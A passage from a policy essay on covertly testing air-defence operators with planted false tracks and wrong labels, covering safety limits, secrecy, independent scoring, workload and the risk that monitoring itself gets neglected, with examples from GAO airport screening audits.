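**Planting false targets on a live weapon's console could get somebody killed.** An operator might fire at one, or be dealing with it when a real missile arrives. A false track could also travel over a data link to another battery, whose crew would take it as confirmation. Testers should therefore never put false targets on a console that can fire or that shares its tracks. Hunter and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about nuclear command, where they would allow planted errors only in a dedicated training setting. The battery could use a spare console with no connection to the launchers or the data link. The test would be less realistic because operators would know that no aircraft was in danger, but timing their responses to real alarms would provide a partial check on the results.

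It is reasonable to keep the results secret, because an enemy could exploit a published list of the errors that operators miss. But secrecy makes the programme harder to improve. Becker and colleagues note that American airport scores are classified, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether anyone is choosing the best settings for the tests. The military could give the full results to a few researchers with security clearance, and publish only how many units ran the tests and how many faults remained open past their deadline.

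Vendors may judge their own products too kindly, and so may commanders. GAO's *Aviation Security* describes covert tests in which people tried to carry forbidden items through American airport checkpoints. When outside contractors ran the tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than when local staff ran them. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. The gap narrowed after headquarters discussed the results with the airports' security directors. The developer should help design realistic errors, but people outside both the company and the battery should choose and score the tests. They need to run only a regular sample to check whether the battery's own scores are believable.

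**Operators are already busy.** A test that hides 20 wrong labels among 1,000 simulated tracks each quarter takes each operator about five and a half hours at 20 seconds a track, or 26 minutes a week. The battery should take this time from existing training rather than sleep. Reports and reviews add more work, which software can reduce by filling in times and equipment status from the log. If a battery is too short of people to spare 26 minutes a week, the monthly review should record the shortage as a finding.

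Hunter and colleagues warn that tests can also damage morale by making people anxious about being tricked, or teach them to reject good advice. They recommend debriefing people after each drill and giving a simple warning before any stronger measure. Their proposal is reasonable, but they did not test it on real workers.

**Monitoring could become one more neglected backup.** This is the most serious objection, because it has already happened at airports. GAO found that American officials had switched off projected threats on some new X-ray machines for long periods because of software problems. In the 2013 fiscal year, nearly 14% of airports sent in no results. Headquarters had no process for checking whether airports had submitted their results, and did not track whether they carried out the recommendations from covert tests. The screening agency eventually responded to the missing data,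 and GAO (2016) now lists its recommendation on complete reporting as implemented.

To avoid this, a battery's headquarters should treat a missing monthly report as a failed test and send somebody to find out why it is missing. The outside team can also test the reviewers, for example by adding a fictional fault to a training copy of the log and seeing whether anyone mentions it at the next meeting. If a measure has led to no decision in two years, the battery should change or drop it.

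An armed force can also test whether the whole programme is worth the effort. It could start with half its batteries, chosen at random, and have the same outside team test every battery before the programme begins and again a year later. If the batteries in the programme caught no more wrong labels than the rest, or caught more only by rejecting many more correct labels, the force should revise the programme before extending it.
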